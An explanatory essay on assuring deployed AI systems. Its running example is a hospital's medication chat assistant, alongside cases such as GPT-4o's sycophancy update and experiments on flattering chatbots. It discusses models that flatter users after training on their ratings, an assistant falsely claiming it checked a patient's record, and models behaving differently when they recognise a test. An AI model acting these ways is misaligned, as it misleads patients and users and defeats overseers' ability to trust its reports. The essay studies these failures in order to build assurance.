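# Assuring the Safety Properties of AI Systems While They Are in Use

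## What it means to assure an AI system that is already in use

In engineering, assurance means grounds for justified confidence in a claim about a system. Regulators have long demanded such grounds from the builders of aircraft and nuclear reactors, and hospitals and governments now want them from artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Much of what these companies can offer comes from tests they run before release, but people then depend on the system for months or years while its settings, its users and the facts behind its answers keep changing. Assuring a system in use means having good reason to believe, on any given day in that period, that it is still robust (its behaviour holds up when inputs are odd or hostile) and still honest (it does not state or imply what its own information contradicts).

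Suppose a hospital gives its patients a chat assistant that answers questions about their medicines, such as when to take a tablet or what to do about a missed dose. If it handles 20,000 conversations a day, even a fault that appears in only one conversation in a thousand would reach 20 patients a day, or about 7,300 a year.

### The model and the system around it

The assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. The developer then fixes the weights, tests the model and releases it. After release, conversations usually do not change the weights. If a patient corrects the assistant on Monday, the correction will not carry over to Tuesday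 unless a separate memory feature stores it and feeds it back in as text.

Patients never deal with the model alone. What they use is a deployed system, and the hospital's would have roughly these parts around the model:

- Instructions, often called the system prompt: standing text that the model receives ahead of every conversation, such as an order to send anyone with chest pain to the emergency line.
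- Tools: functions that the model can call, including one that opens the patient's medication record.
- Filters: separate programs that block certain questions or answers.
- Serving software, which spreads requests over many computers and picks each next word from the probabilities that the model computes.
- The users themselves, whose wording and habits determine what the rest of the system has to cope with.

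Responsibility for these parts is divided. The AI company that trained the model is the developer. The hospital is the deployer, since it offers the assistant to the public and chooses the instructions and tools, though it may well hire a software firm to do the work. Patients are the users. The assistant also affects people who don't use it, such as a toddler whose father asks how much paracetamol to give, or a pharmacist who takes the phone call when an answer confuses somebody. The developer can replace the model with a newer one, and the hospital can rewrite the instructions in an afternoon, but the patient sees the same chat window after either update.

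Changes to the parts of an AI system around the model can noticeably alter its behaviour even when the weights stay the same. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes three such changes that made its programming assistant, Claude Code, worse in March and April 2026. Anthropic first lowered the default amount of reasoning. Then a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Finally, Anthropic added a line to the instructions that, among other limits, held final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The line passed several weeks of internal testing, but one test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line. The API, through which other firms' programs send text directly to a model, was unaffected.

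Serving software can cause problems by itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that degraded answers that August and September. One sent requests to the wrong group of servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The company's regular evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Both episodes concern quality, not safety, and both accounts come from the company itself. Similar faults could still affect safety, because the hospital's rule about chest pain is in the same kind of instruction text as a word limit, and an answer about a dose passes through the same kind of servers.

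When an AI system in use changes, outsiders usually see only an unexplained shift in its behavior. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked several chatbots to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim that mainstream biology rejects. Around the end of October 2025, the web version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave ratings from 10 to 92. Two weeks later, with no documented version change, its ratings had settled between 70 and 75. Through the developer interface, the same model averaged 24.8 both times, so anyone watching only that interface would have seen no sign of the shift. This evidence covers one claim and one product, and the researchers had to infer an unannounced configuration change from outside.

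### Verification, validation and the limits of the job

Systems engineers distinguish verification from validation. NASA's handbook for its engineers defines verification as proof that a product complies with its requirements. Each requirement is a "shall" statement that engineers can check by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. The handbook describes validation as evidence that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. The Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), an online reference work, makes the same distinction. Its *System Verification* article ties verification to specified requirements, and its *Validation (glossary)* entry summarizes validation as "The right system was built."

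A system can pass verification and fail validation, or the reverse. Suppose the hospital requires the assistant to answer only from approved leaflets. Testers read a thousand answers and trace every one to a leaflet, which verifies the requirement. But if many patients misread the language in the leaflets, people will still take the wrong dose, and the assistant fails validation. Conversely, an assistant that keeps straying outside the leaflets fails verification, even though it may give patients exactly the help they need.

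Validation is more demanding than verification because it depends on the system's surroundings. NASA wants the expected operators or users to carry it out whenever possible, in the intended operational environment. For the assistant, that means patients typing on their phones at night, some of them in pain, rather than hospital staff trying out sample questions in a meeting room. A good result may no longer hold when the patients, the medicines or the instructions change, so the hospital then has to ask again two questions from a diagram by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering: "Did we build it right?" and "Did we build the right thing?"

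Neither question can be answered until someone has written down what the system is for. A system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which its engineers intend it to work properly. The term comes from automated driving, where a manufacturer might state that a car drives itself only on motorways, by day, in dry weather. The hospital's domain could be adult patients of the hospital, writing in English about medicines on their own list, with emergencies going to the phone line. The father asking about his toddler is outside this domain and doesn't know it, so the assistant needs some way to recognise such a conversation and hand it to a person. The hospital can't easily predict how often this will happen, so it finds out by examining real conversations.

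That share of stray conversations is an in-use property, a property of the system as run with its real users, tools and settings over a stated period. The proportion of last month's conversations in which the assistant gave advice about the wrong drug describes the whole system during that month, whereas a model's score on a medical exam describes only the model under exam conditions and stays true of that model forever.

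### Two claims about the hospital's assistant

The hospital wants to make two claims about the assistant. One, about robustness, is that it handles misspelt drug names and odd phrasing safely. For example, a patient who types "hydroxalazine" could mean hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, or hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. The assistant responds safely if it asks which drug the patient means, finds the answer in the patient's record, or refers the patient to a pharmacist, however clumsily. It responds unsafely if it guesses and gives a dose.

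Whether the claim holds depends on much more than the model. The patient's phone may have autocorrected the word before the assistant received it. The record might show only one of the two drugs, which would resolve the doubt if the tool that opens the record is working that day. An instruction to keep answers short, added for good reasons, could lead the assistant to leave out the clarifying question.

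The claim about honesty is that the assistant never tells a patient it has checked a record that it did not open. A patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her tablets. The assistant replies that it has checked her record and found no conflict, but the system's log contains no sign that the record was opened, perhaps because the tool timed out. Even if the advice is correct, the claim is broken, because she now believes the advice is based on her record when it isn't.

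It makes little sense to test the model alone for false claims of having consulted a record. Without a tool, it has no record to open, and there is no log to compare with its reply. In the running system, the check is fairly simple in outline. Evaluators find every reply that mentions having consulted the record and look in the log for the matching action.

### What the voting test measured

In the autumn of 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, the difference between a model and a deployed system became a public dispute. A democracy research nonprofit had commissioned a test of seven chatbot services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The testers took voters' questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. According to Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms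 Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9%, the error could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

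In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson objected that the testers had done part of their work through the developer interface, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had separately checked Claude's answers through that interface against its answers on the web and found the results comparable.

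The objection is reasonable in principle. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) notes that chat products can carry moderation filters and special instructions that the developer interface lacks, and that these can greatly change the output. If that happened here, the one-in-three figure partly describes a configuration that few voters ever used. The testers' reply relies on the right test, which is to run both versions and compare them. But the comparison was internal and covered only Claude, so an outsider can't judge how similar the "comparable" results were.

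Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) made a more thorough comparison, though on different questions, in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent identical prompts through both channels to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families, within seconds of each other, and repeated every query five times. Across nine standard tests, the systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the developer interface, and their answers there were slightly more consistent from one run to the next. The gap varied widely, and on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points higher through the developer interface. The ranking of the seven systems carried over only partly, with an average rank correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean an identical order.

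The researchers then tried to make the developer interface behave like the chat product. They added publicly circulated versions of the products' hidden instructions and varied the settings for reasoning and word selection. None of these changes reliably eliminated the difference in behavior. The researchers could not confirm that both channels ran exactly the same model, which may explain part of the difference.

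The chat products did worse on average, which supports the narrow point that a score obtained through one channel needs separate evidence before anyone applies it to the other. The result does not justify criticizing Anthropic, because Wang and colleagues switched off web search wherever they could, and a correct answer about this year's registration deadline may depend on search.

Measuring the real product solves that problem, but the results can go out of date. For *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had volunteers install a browser extension that asked ChatGPT election questions through their own accounts. The study had 160 participants before the vote and 167 about a week after it. Before the vote, 78% of the answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy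 Works, a nonprofit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into the product. Afterward, none did. Outright recommendations of a candidate rose from 2 answers in 576 to 34 in 616. The analysis is preliminary, and the cause is unclear. The questions in the second round were in the past tense, so ChatGPT may have been reacting to the wording or to the election being over. Either way, an accurate description of ChatGPT's sources at the start of November would have been wrong two weeks later.

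The hospital is in the same position, with patients in place of voters. It may have good test results for the model from the spring, some of them obtained through a developer interface, but the assistant's instructions may have changed twice since then. The hospital needs to know what evidence, gathered when, would justify confidence in its two claims while patients are relying on the assistant's answers.

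## Value as the benefit that stakeholders perceive

The hospital has picked two claims to make about its assistant, but it could have picked others, such as that replies arrive within three seconds or that patients understand them. Gathering good evidence for any of these takes money and staff time, so the hospital needs a way to decide which properties to gather it for. Systems engineers usually start from value, meaning the benefit a system brings to its stakeholders.

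### What engineers mean by value

SEBoK's *Value (glossary)* describes value as the amount of benefit that a thing, feature or capability provides to various stakeholders. It keeps value strictly separate from cost, because value depends on the problem people need solved, while cost depends on the particular solution and changes from one design to the next. A patient who asks about a missed tablet gets the same benefit from a correct answer whether it comes from a nurse by phone or from a chatbot, though the two services cost very different amounts. The entry also lists a rival definition, benefit divided by cost, and treats it as "value for money".

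Definitions of a stakeholder vary in breadth. SEBoK's *Stakeholder (glossary)* quotes one from international standards that covers anyone with a right, share, claim or interest in a system. In 1984 the management scholar Edward Freeman proposed another, which includes anyone who can affect an organisation's objectives or is affected by their achievement. Under Freeman's definition, the toddler whose father asks about paracetamol clearly counts. Glinz and Wieringa, who study how engineers establish what a system must do, also list "negative stakeholders", the people whom a system harms.

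*Beneficial AI systems* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, applies these ideas to AI. It covers functional, economic, cultural, personal and other benefits "as perceived by their stakeholders", and groups stakeholders by whether they make the system, use it, or are affected by it from outside. It also expresses value as benefit minus cost, whereas SEBoK's definition leaves out cost. SEBoK's definition works better for choosing what to assure, because a property doesn't matter any less to patients when testing it becomes expensive.

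Costs often can't be subtracted from benefits, because the two may share no common measure. ISO/IEC gives the example of an AI system that helps to preserve a nearly lost language. The cultural benefit can't be measured in the same units as the cost of development and computing. The document therefore treats value as a set of components. One system is then clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on every component. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how much of one component to give up for another.

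A separate standard, ISO/IEC's *Quality-in-use model* (2023), deals with the effects of using a product in a specified context. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019*, a summary on a website about software quality, lists the model's three characteristics:

- Beneficialness is the extent of benefit that results from use. It includes usability, accessibility and whether the product meets its quality requirements in use.
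- Freedom from risk is the extent to which the system reduces risks to money, health, human life, society and the environment.
- Acceptability is how favourably people respond to the system, including whether they have verifiable grounds for their confidence in it.

A satisfaction score combines beneficialness, acceptability and risk in one number. A patient's thumbs-up is good evidence that she finds the assistant acceptable and weaker evidence that it helped her. It is almost no evidence about risk, because a patient who has just received a wrong dose has no reason to be displeased yet. The 2023 revision also created a need for new ways to measure beneficialness and acceptability, according to the abstract of *Measurement and quantification of quality characteristics in quality-in-use*.

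Value as perceived benefit is distinct from "values" in the plural, which SEBoK's entry describes as shared beliefs about what matters, such as truth or fairness. The common AI term "value alignment" builds on this moral meaning and refers to the effort to make an AI system act in line with human intentions or moral principles. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) uses the same sense when it mentions "aligning model values with people's welfare". Perceived benefit and moral values can conflict. A reply that tells a frightened patient her symptoms are nothing has immediate value to her because it comforts her, but it violates the value of honesty if the system's own information suggests they may be serious.

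### The assistant from four sides

For the hospital's assistant, the main groups would probably count benefits and drawbacks roughly like this:

| Stakeholder | Counts as benefit | Counts as drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | A quick, clear, kind answer at any hour | Follow-up questions, or advice to ring someone else |
| Pharmacists | Fewer routine calls, and callers who already know the basics | Calls from people whom an answer has confused |
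| The hospital | Shorter phone queues, lower costs, patients who keep taking their medicines | Complaints, lawsuits, a bill for every conversation |
| The regulator | Few injuries, and records that inspectors can read | Errors that leave no trace |

These lists conflict in ordinary conversations. If the assistant asks the patient who types "hydroxalazine" which of two drugs she means, the regulator is content, but the patient may be annoyed and the hospital pays for a longer exchange. If it refers her to a pharmacist, the pharmacist loses part of the benefit that made the assistant attractive. Full logs would please the regulator, but some patients would rather the hospital kept no record of their questions about antidepressants. Patients also disagree. Someone with a single prescription wants speed, while someone on twelve medicines may welcome every extra question.

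### The argument for letting perceived benefit decide

Lavi and Reich (2023), in *System Value Analysis*, argue that value does not exist without someone to appreciate it. A feature adds value only if some stakeholder wants it, and an unwanted feature lowers the value of the whole because it used up resources. If the same reasoning holds for assurance, it runs as follows:

1. A system exists to benefit its stakeholders, so scarce effort should go first to the properties on which most of that benefit depends.
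2. Stakeholders can tell whether a system benefits them.
3. Engineers can find out the judgments of everyone who has a stake.
4. Engineers can combine those judgments into one order of priority.
5. The judgments come late enough to take in the system's important effects.
6. Perceived benefit should therefore decide which properties to assure.

Defining value as the benefit that stakeholders perceive has many advantages. It keeps engineers from spending a year proving something no patient cares about, and it draws on things patients know and engineers don't, such as that the chat window is useless with a screen reader. Consumer software companies already work in a similar way, using ratings and live comparisons between versions. The first premise is hard to dispute. The second, that people can tell what benefits them, had an unusually public test in the spring of 2025.

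### The ChatGPT update that users liked

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flatter users or agree with them too readily. By OpenAI's account, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

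Training was part of the cause. In the stage that OpenAI describes, the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

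Before the launch, OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and tracking their ratings, preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable numbers and decided to launch. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage the behaviour. By Sunday, April 27, after two days of monitoring usage and feedback, OpenAI could see that the model was not meeting expectations. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

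This process relied on user approval twice, first as a training signal and then as a test result. If people tend to reward flattery, a model that learns from their ratings will flatter them, and an A/B test that counts their ratings will then show an improvement. The A/B test was therefore not an independent check on the ratings used in training.

A defender of perceived benefit can fairly reply that users did notice the problem, though not when rating a single reply, since their feedback was among the signals that exposed it within a weekend. OpenAI's first explanation was similarly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But users don't come to agree when given more time. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports serious concern in about 9.5% of the user discussions it covers, including fears that ChatGPT would validate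 harmful thoughts, while other users found the same trait supportive and used ChatGPT as an accessible form of therapy.

### Experiments on flattering advice

To learn whether people rate advice highly even when it worsens their judgment, researchers have to assign people at random to flattering and unflattering advice, because an incident at one company can't show this. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments that used this design and were preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed their plans in advance. The researchers first measured how common flattery is, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The forum had found the poster at fault in every case, but 11 leading models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

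In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. These effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, at 43% to 62% and 21% to 28% respectively. In letters to the other person, 75% of the unflattering group apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of the flattering group.

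Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. After the live chat, they also trusted the flattering chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human lowered their opinion of it but did not make them less susceptible to the flattery.

Some of the gap may come from the choice of chatbots compared. According to the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which reported two of the three experiments, both chatbots in the live test were versions of GPT-4o. One was told to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Participants may have rated the second chatbot lower because it scolded them. There was no neutral version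 because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The real quarrels also had no outside verdict, so nobody knows how many participants were correct to think they were in the right. The case that people misjudge is stronger for the imagined quarrels, on which the forum had given its view.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. Participants consistently found the flattering chatbot more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one. Yet those who used it reported less satisfaction with their dealings with real people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against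 5.70 in the neutral group. That difference is small, it comes from a measure that the researchers had labelled exploratory, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others. The harm appeared in people's feelings about friends and family, so even honest ratings of the conversations would not have shown it.

In a further experiment by the same team, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many of them may therefore have judged correctly that it gave them what they wanted, which was to feel understood. In ISO/IEC's terms, they gained on one component of benefit, and the rating did not measure any change in the others.

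The wording of the question also affects how people rate chatbots. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated chatbots specifically for flattery separated the highly flattering ones from the others by 2.32 standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. People can evidently recognize flattery when asked to look for it, yet Cheng and colleagues found that participants called the flattering chatbot objective or fair about as often as the other one. Perhaps people forget to discount flattery when they take advice. For the hospital, asking patients "Did the assistant correct you when you were mistaken?" would probably be more informative than "Was this helpful?"

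Delayed harm is a particular danger with medicines. Suppose a patient tells a hospital's AI assistant that she feels fine and plans to stop her blood-pressure tablets. The assistant praises her for listening to her body, and she gives the reply a thumbs-up. If she has a stroke four months later, nobody is likely to connect it to that exchange, and the hospital will still count her as a satisfied patient.

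### Who gets asked, and how to add up the answers

Each quarrel in these experiments involved another person, who never rated the advice. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view. A survey of the hospital assistant's users would also miss people. The toddler can't fill it in, and the users won't include patients who read too little English to use the assistant or who gave up after a bad first answer. NASA warns its engineers that key stakeholders other than customers and users may be harder to identify. Lavi and Reich observe that indirect stakeholders usually take no part in design. Their worked example, an analysis of Tesla's Model Y car, includes a full section on benefits to society, which they drew from academic and press publications and company reports.

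Even if the hospital did manage to ask everyone, it would have to combine their answers, and the method it used could decide the outcome. Suppose it can afford to assure only one of two properties: that the assistant gives quick, definite answers, or that it refers doubtful questions to a pharmacist. Each group scores the benefit of each property out of ten. For quick answers, the patients give 8, the pharmacists 4, the hospital 7 and the regulator 3. For referral, they give 5, 6, 5 and 8. Referral has the higher total, 24 to 22. But if the hospital counts the patients' scores twice, which is reasonable because there are so many patients, quick answers come out ahead, 30 to 29.

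The hospital cannot work out from the scores which weights to use. Lavi and Reich gave every dimension of the car's value equal weight, as a starting assumption that they expect to relax. Glinz and Wieringa write that stakeholders are not equally important and that engineers must rank them. They are right, but someone then has to do the ranking on grounds other than perceived benefit. The scores may also not be comparable, because a patient's 8 for convenience and a regulator's 8 for fewer injuries share no unit.

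Averages also hide rare harm. If one conversation in a thousand goes dangerously wrong, 19,980 of a day's 20,000 conversations may still earn a good rating, and the resulting satisfaction score of 99.9% would look excellent to a board.

### How far the engineers' reply goes

Systems engineers would object that their discipline does not define needs only by asking stakeholders. *Stakeholder Needs Definition*, a SEBoK article by Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan, recommends that engineers also work through risks, laws, technical constraints and every stage of the system's life. In its coffee maker example, the need for four colours comes from a marketing survey, while the need for the machine not to brew unless a container is in place comes from an analysis of what users might do wrong, so no customer has to request it.

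The hospital can address much of the problem this way. The article warns that leaving out a relevant stakeholder often leads to missed needs and failed validation, and it recommends that teams review their list of stakeholders periodically. To validate the assistant, the hospital would check whether patients took the right dose. This is slower and more expensive than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the chat.

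The most important part of the reply is to treat safety as a limit on the design. NASA describes some interested parties, such as Congress, as setting broad constraints within which a project should meet its customers' needs. Suppose the hospital scores each satisfied patient as one point and each dangerous dose as minus 500. A day with 19,980 satisfied patients and 20 dangerous doses comes out 9,980 points ahead, and the assistant looks like a success. If the hospital instead sets a limit of, say, one dangerous dose a month, the same day is a clear failure, and no number of satisfied patients can make up for it. ISO/IEC suggests something close to this when it proposes a "high or prohibitive cost" for certain negative impacts, since a cost too large for any benefit to outweigh works as a limit.

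The reply refutes the crude version of the argument, in which ratings decide, but it has two weak spots. First, limits also come from people's judgments about what matters, usually those of regulators, doctors and lawyers. Someone still has to decide whom to ask and how much weight to give them, though the groups are smaller and the procedures more careful. Second, a limit protects people only if someone checks that the system stays within it. OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the update, but it had no test for the rule and no policy of stopping a launch over it. It promised both afterwards.

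The reply is weaker still when a system's purpose changes. Engineers validate a system against an intended use, but general chatbots acquire new uses after release. OpenAI wrote that it was seeing much more use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus. The quality-in-use standard calls for a new statement of the context of use when the context changes. This is sound advice, but a company can follow it only if it notices the change. The hospital's job is easier because it can limit its assistant to medicines, though patients will still tell it their worries.

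Stakeholders' judgments can therefore help the hospital find properties worth assuring, but their indifference to a property is not a good reason to leave it out. The hospital should worry most about properties whose failure nobody would notice. The honesty claim is the clearest case. If the assistant cannot open a patient's record but tells her it has checked it, she is likely to be more satisfied than if it had told her the truth, so satisfaction could rise as the claim fails. The robustness claim is similar, since a confident guess at a misspelt drug name feels like better service than a clarifying question. Both claims belong among the limits, and the hospital still has to write down how many failures of each it will tolerate, over what period and in which conversations.

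## Assurance as justified confidence in a claim

The hospital's honesty claim, "The assistant never tells a patient it has checked a record that it did not open", does not yet specify what counts as telling, what period "never" covers or how sure the hospital has to be. Engineers have a standard vocabulary for settling such questions, and ISO published the latest edition in December 2025.

### What the standard defines and what it leaves out

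ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), Part 1 of standard 15026, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A hospital director who trusts the assistant because a salesman was persuasive has no good grounds for that confidence, and so has no assurance. Assurance is also about a claim, so "this AI is assured" means little unless it is clear what the AI is assured to do.

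A claim in this sense is a true-or-false statement that can contain:

- a property, defined without ambiguity;
- limits on the property's value;
- the period for which the claim applies, and any uncertainty about that period;
- the conditions under which it applies, and any uncertainty about those conditions;
- limits on the uncertainty, meaning how unsure anyone may be that the value stays within its limits.

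Evidence is data that an argument uses to support the claim, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations or audits. An assurance case puts the claim, the argument and the evidence into a form that others can audit. The standard requires the argument to be sound, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises and every premise is true. Nobody can be certain that every premise is true, so in practice a document counts as an assurance case only until someone finds a false premise.

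The standard also defines a critical property as one that the primary stakeholders agree has serious consequences. ISO defines a consequence as an outcome that affects someone's objectives, for better or worse, so the properties that most need assurance are those on which much of the benefit or harm depends. But this definition has the same weaknesses as perceived benefit, since the primary stakeholders may not consider harm to other people or harm that they never notice.

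The ISO standard excludes the vocabulary and concepts for assuring a service "operated and managed on an ongoing basis", which is where the hospital needs help. An airline can have an engine inspected before anyone flies, but the hospital pays for access to a model on the developer's computers, and the developer can change the serving software overnight. The standard's definitions still work for such a service, because a claim has a duration and the standard allows for claims that a system will keep a property continuously. But the hospital won't find agreed terms for who must give notice of a change, when evidence expires, or who answers for the claim between one version and the next. It will have to write these terms itself, probably into its contract with the developer.

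### Five things that assurance is not

Assurance requires both test results and a reason to think they bear on the claim. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) separate a measured claim from the useful claim that people derive from it. For the hospital, the measured claim might be that scorers found no false statement about a record in 3,000 staged conversations. The useful claim is that patients can believe the assistant when it says it has checked. Bloomfield and Rushby think that AI evaluation still lacks theories that would justify inferring the useful claim from the measured one.

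Quality assurance concerns how people work, including whether they review changes, keep records and control versions. Bloomfield and Rushby treat such habits as a minimum for trusting any system, since without them nobody knows which version the evidence describes. But a team with good habits can still build the wrong thing. The American aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane.

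An assistant could comply with every rule on data protection and still mislead patients about their records. For this reason, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that a safety case must argue about outcomes. "The system is safe enough" is a suitable conclusion, while "we tested it with the best techniques" is at most part of the support.

Trust is an attitude, and people can hold it without grounds, as the experiments with flattering chatbots suggest.

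A guarantee is a promise or a proof, whereas assurance leaves some uncertainty and requires stating how much. Some researchers hope for "guaranteed safe" AI, in which a program called a verifier would check a system against a formal safety specification and a model of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this proposal better than most but find that it includes only three of the eight steps of critical-systems engineering. It omits, among others, the search for hazards and the check that the safety requirements cover them. A proof that a system meets its specification would do little to show that it is safe if the specification left out the hazard that injures someone.

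### The honesty claim in full

In the standard's form, the hospital's claim could read:

> The hospital is at least 95% confident that, from 1 January to 31 March, at most 1 in 10,000 of the assistant's statements that it has checked a patient's record will be false. This claim covers adult patients using the assistant in English through the hospital's chat window, with the model, instructions and record tool listed in the release file.

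The hospital also has to define a false statement. It could call a statement false if the log doesn't show that the assistant successfully opened that patient's record earlier in the same conversation. "According to your record" would count as a statement of this kind, because honesty covers what the assistant implies.

If the assistant mentions a check in 4,000 of its 20,000 daily conversations, it will do so 360,000 times in the 90 days, so the limit allows 36 false statements. The hospital would rather write "never", but no finite amount of checking could show that the rate will be exactly zero. If a new instruction made the assistant mention the record twice as often, twice as many patients could hear a false statement and the claim would still hold. A fixed ceiling of 36 would prevent that.

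A small assurance case for the claim might have four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows every opening of a record | Engineers compare a week of the log with the record system's own list of visits | The two lists do not miss the same visits |
| The automatic search finds the replies that mention a check | Pharmacists read a random sample of the replies that the search passed over | The assistant keeps using similar wording |
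| False statements stayed within the limit in December's staged conversations | Counts from the test | Patients' conversations resemble the staged ones |
| The system stays as it was in December | The hospital's change records, and notices that the contract requires from the developer | The developer notices and reports every change that matters |

The hospital's case also needs an argument that explains why these rows support the claim. If the log and the search are both reliable, the December count is correct. If the system and the conversations stay similar, the count is also a fair guide to the following quarter.

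Someone should then try to find flaws in the case. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "defeater" for a doubt that reviewers write into the case as a claim of its own. In the hospital's case, one defeater is that the tool sometimes opens a record and gets back a blank page, so the log shows an opening and the assistant reports no conflict between medicines it never saw. The hospital has to either refute this defeater, for instance by counting an opening as successful only if it returns a list of medicines, or openly accept the risk.

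Another weakness is that two of the sub-claims depend on the log. If the log records openings that never happened, the same error could make both the check of the log and the December count look fine. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems with bodies, warns against pooling evidence in this way. It also says that a case should specify the model version, tools and operating domain, and list the changes that call for fresh validation.

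A second hospital might want to buy the same assistant and reuse the case. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a rule against this, under which evidence from one deployment does not transfer to another. The rule may be too strict, since a good record at one hospital is surely some reason for optimism at the next. But the second hospital would need to argue that its patients, instructions and record system are similar enough, and the first hospital's counts can't show that.

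### From passing the tests to behaving well in use

People often go straight from "it passed the tests" to "it will behave well in use". For the honesty claim, the inference needs at least these premises:

1. The rate of false statements in the staged conversations was within the limit. (Tests supply this.)
2. The scoring caught the false statements. (Tests supply this if someone also checks the scorers.)
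3. The low rate was not luck. (Tests supply this if there are enough conversations.)
4. Patients use the same system that the testers used. (Condition: tests alone do not supply this.)
5. Patients' conversations resemble the staged ones in every way that affects the rate. (Condition: tests alone do not supply this.)
6. The model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. (Condition: tests alone do not supply this.)
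7. The system, the patients and their medicines stay similar enough until 31 March. (Duration: tests alone do not supply this.)
8. So the rate of false statements to patients will stay within the limit until 31 March.

The hospital can support the premise about the system by testing through its own chat window and keeping a list of every part and version. To support the premise about conversations, it needs to know what patients type. The premise about recognising tests matters because some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a release about a report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The premise about duration is a prediction, and a test in December can't establish what an engineer will change in February.

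The hospital learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. If the assistant makes false statements about records in realistic staged conversations, the hospital has good reason to expect it to do the same with patients, and can act on that with few further assumptions.

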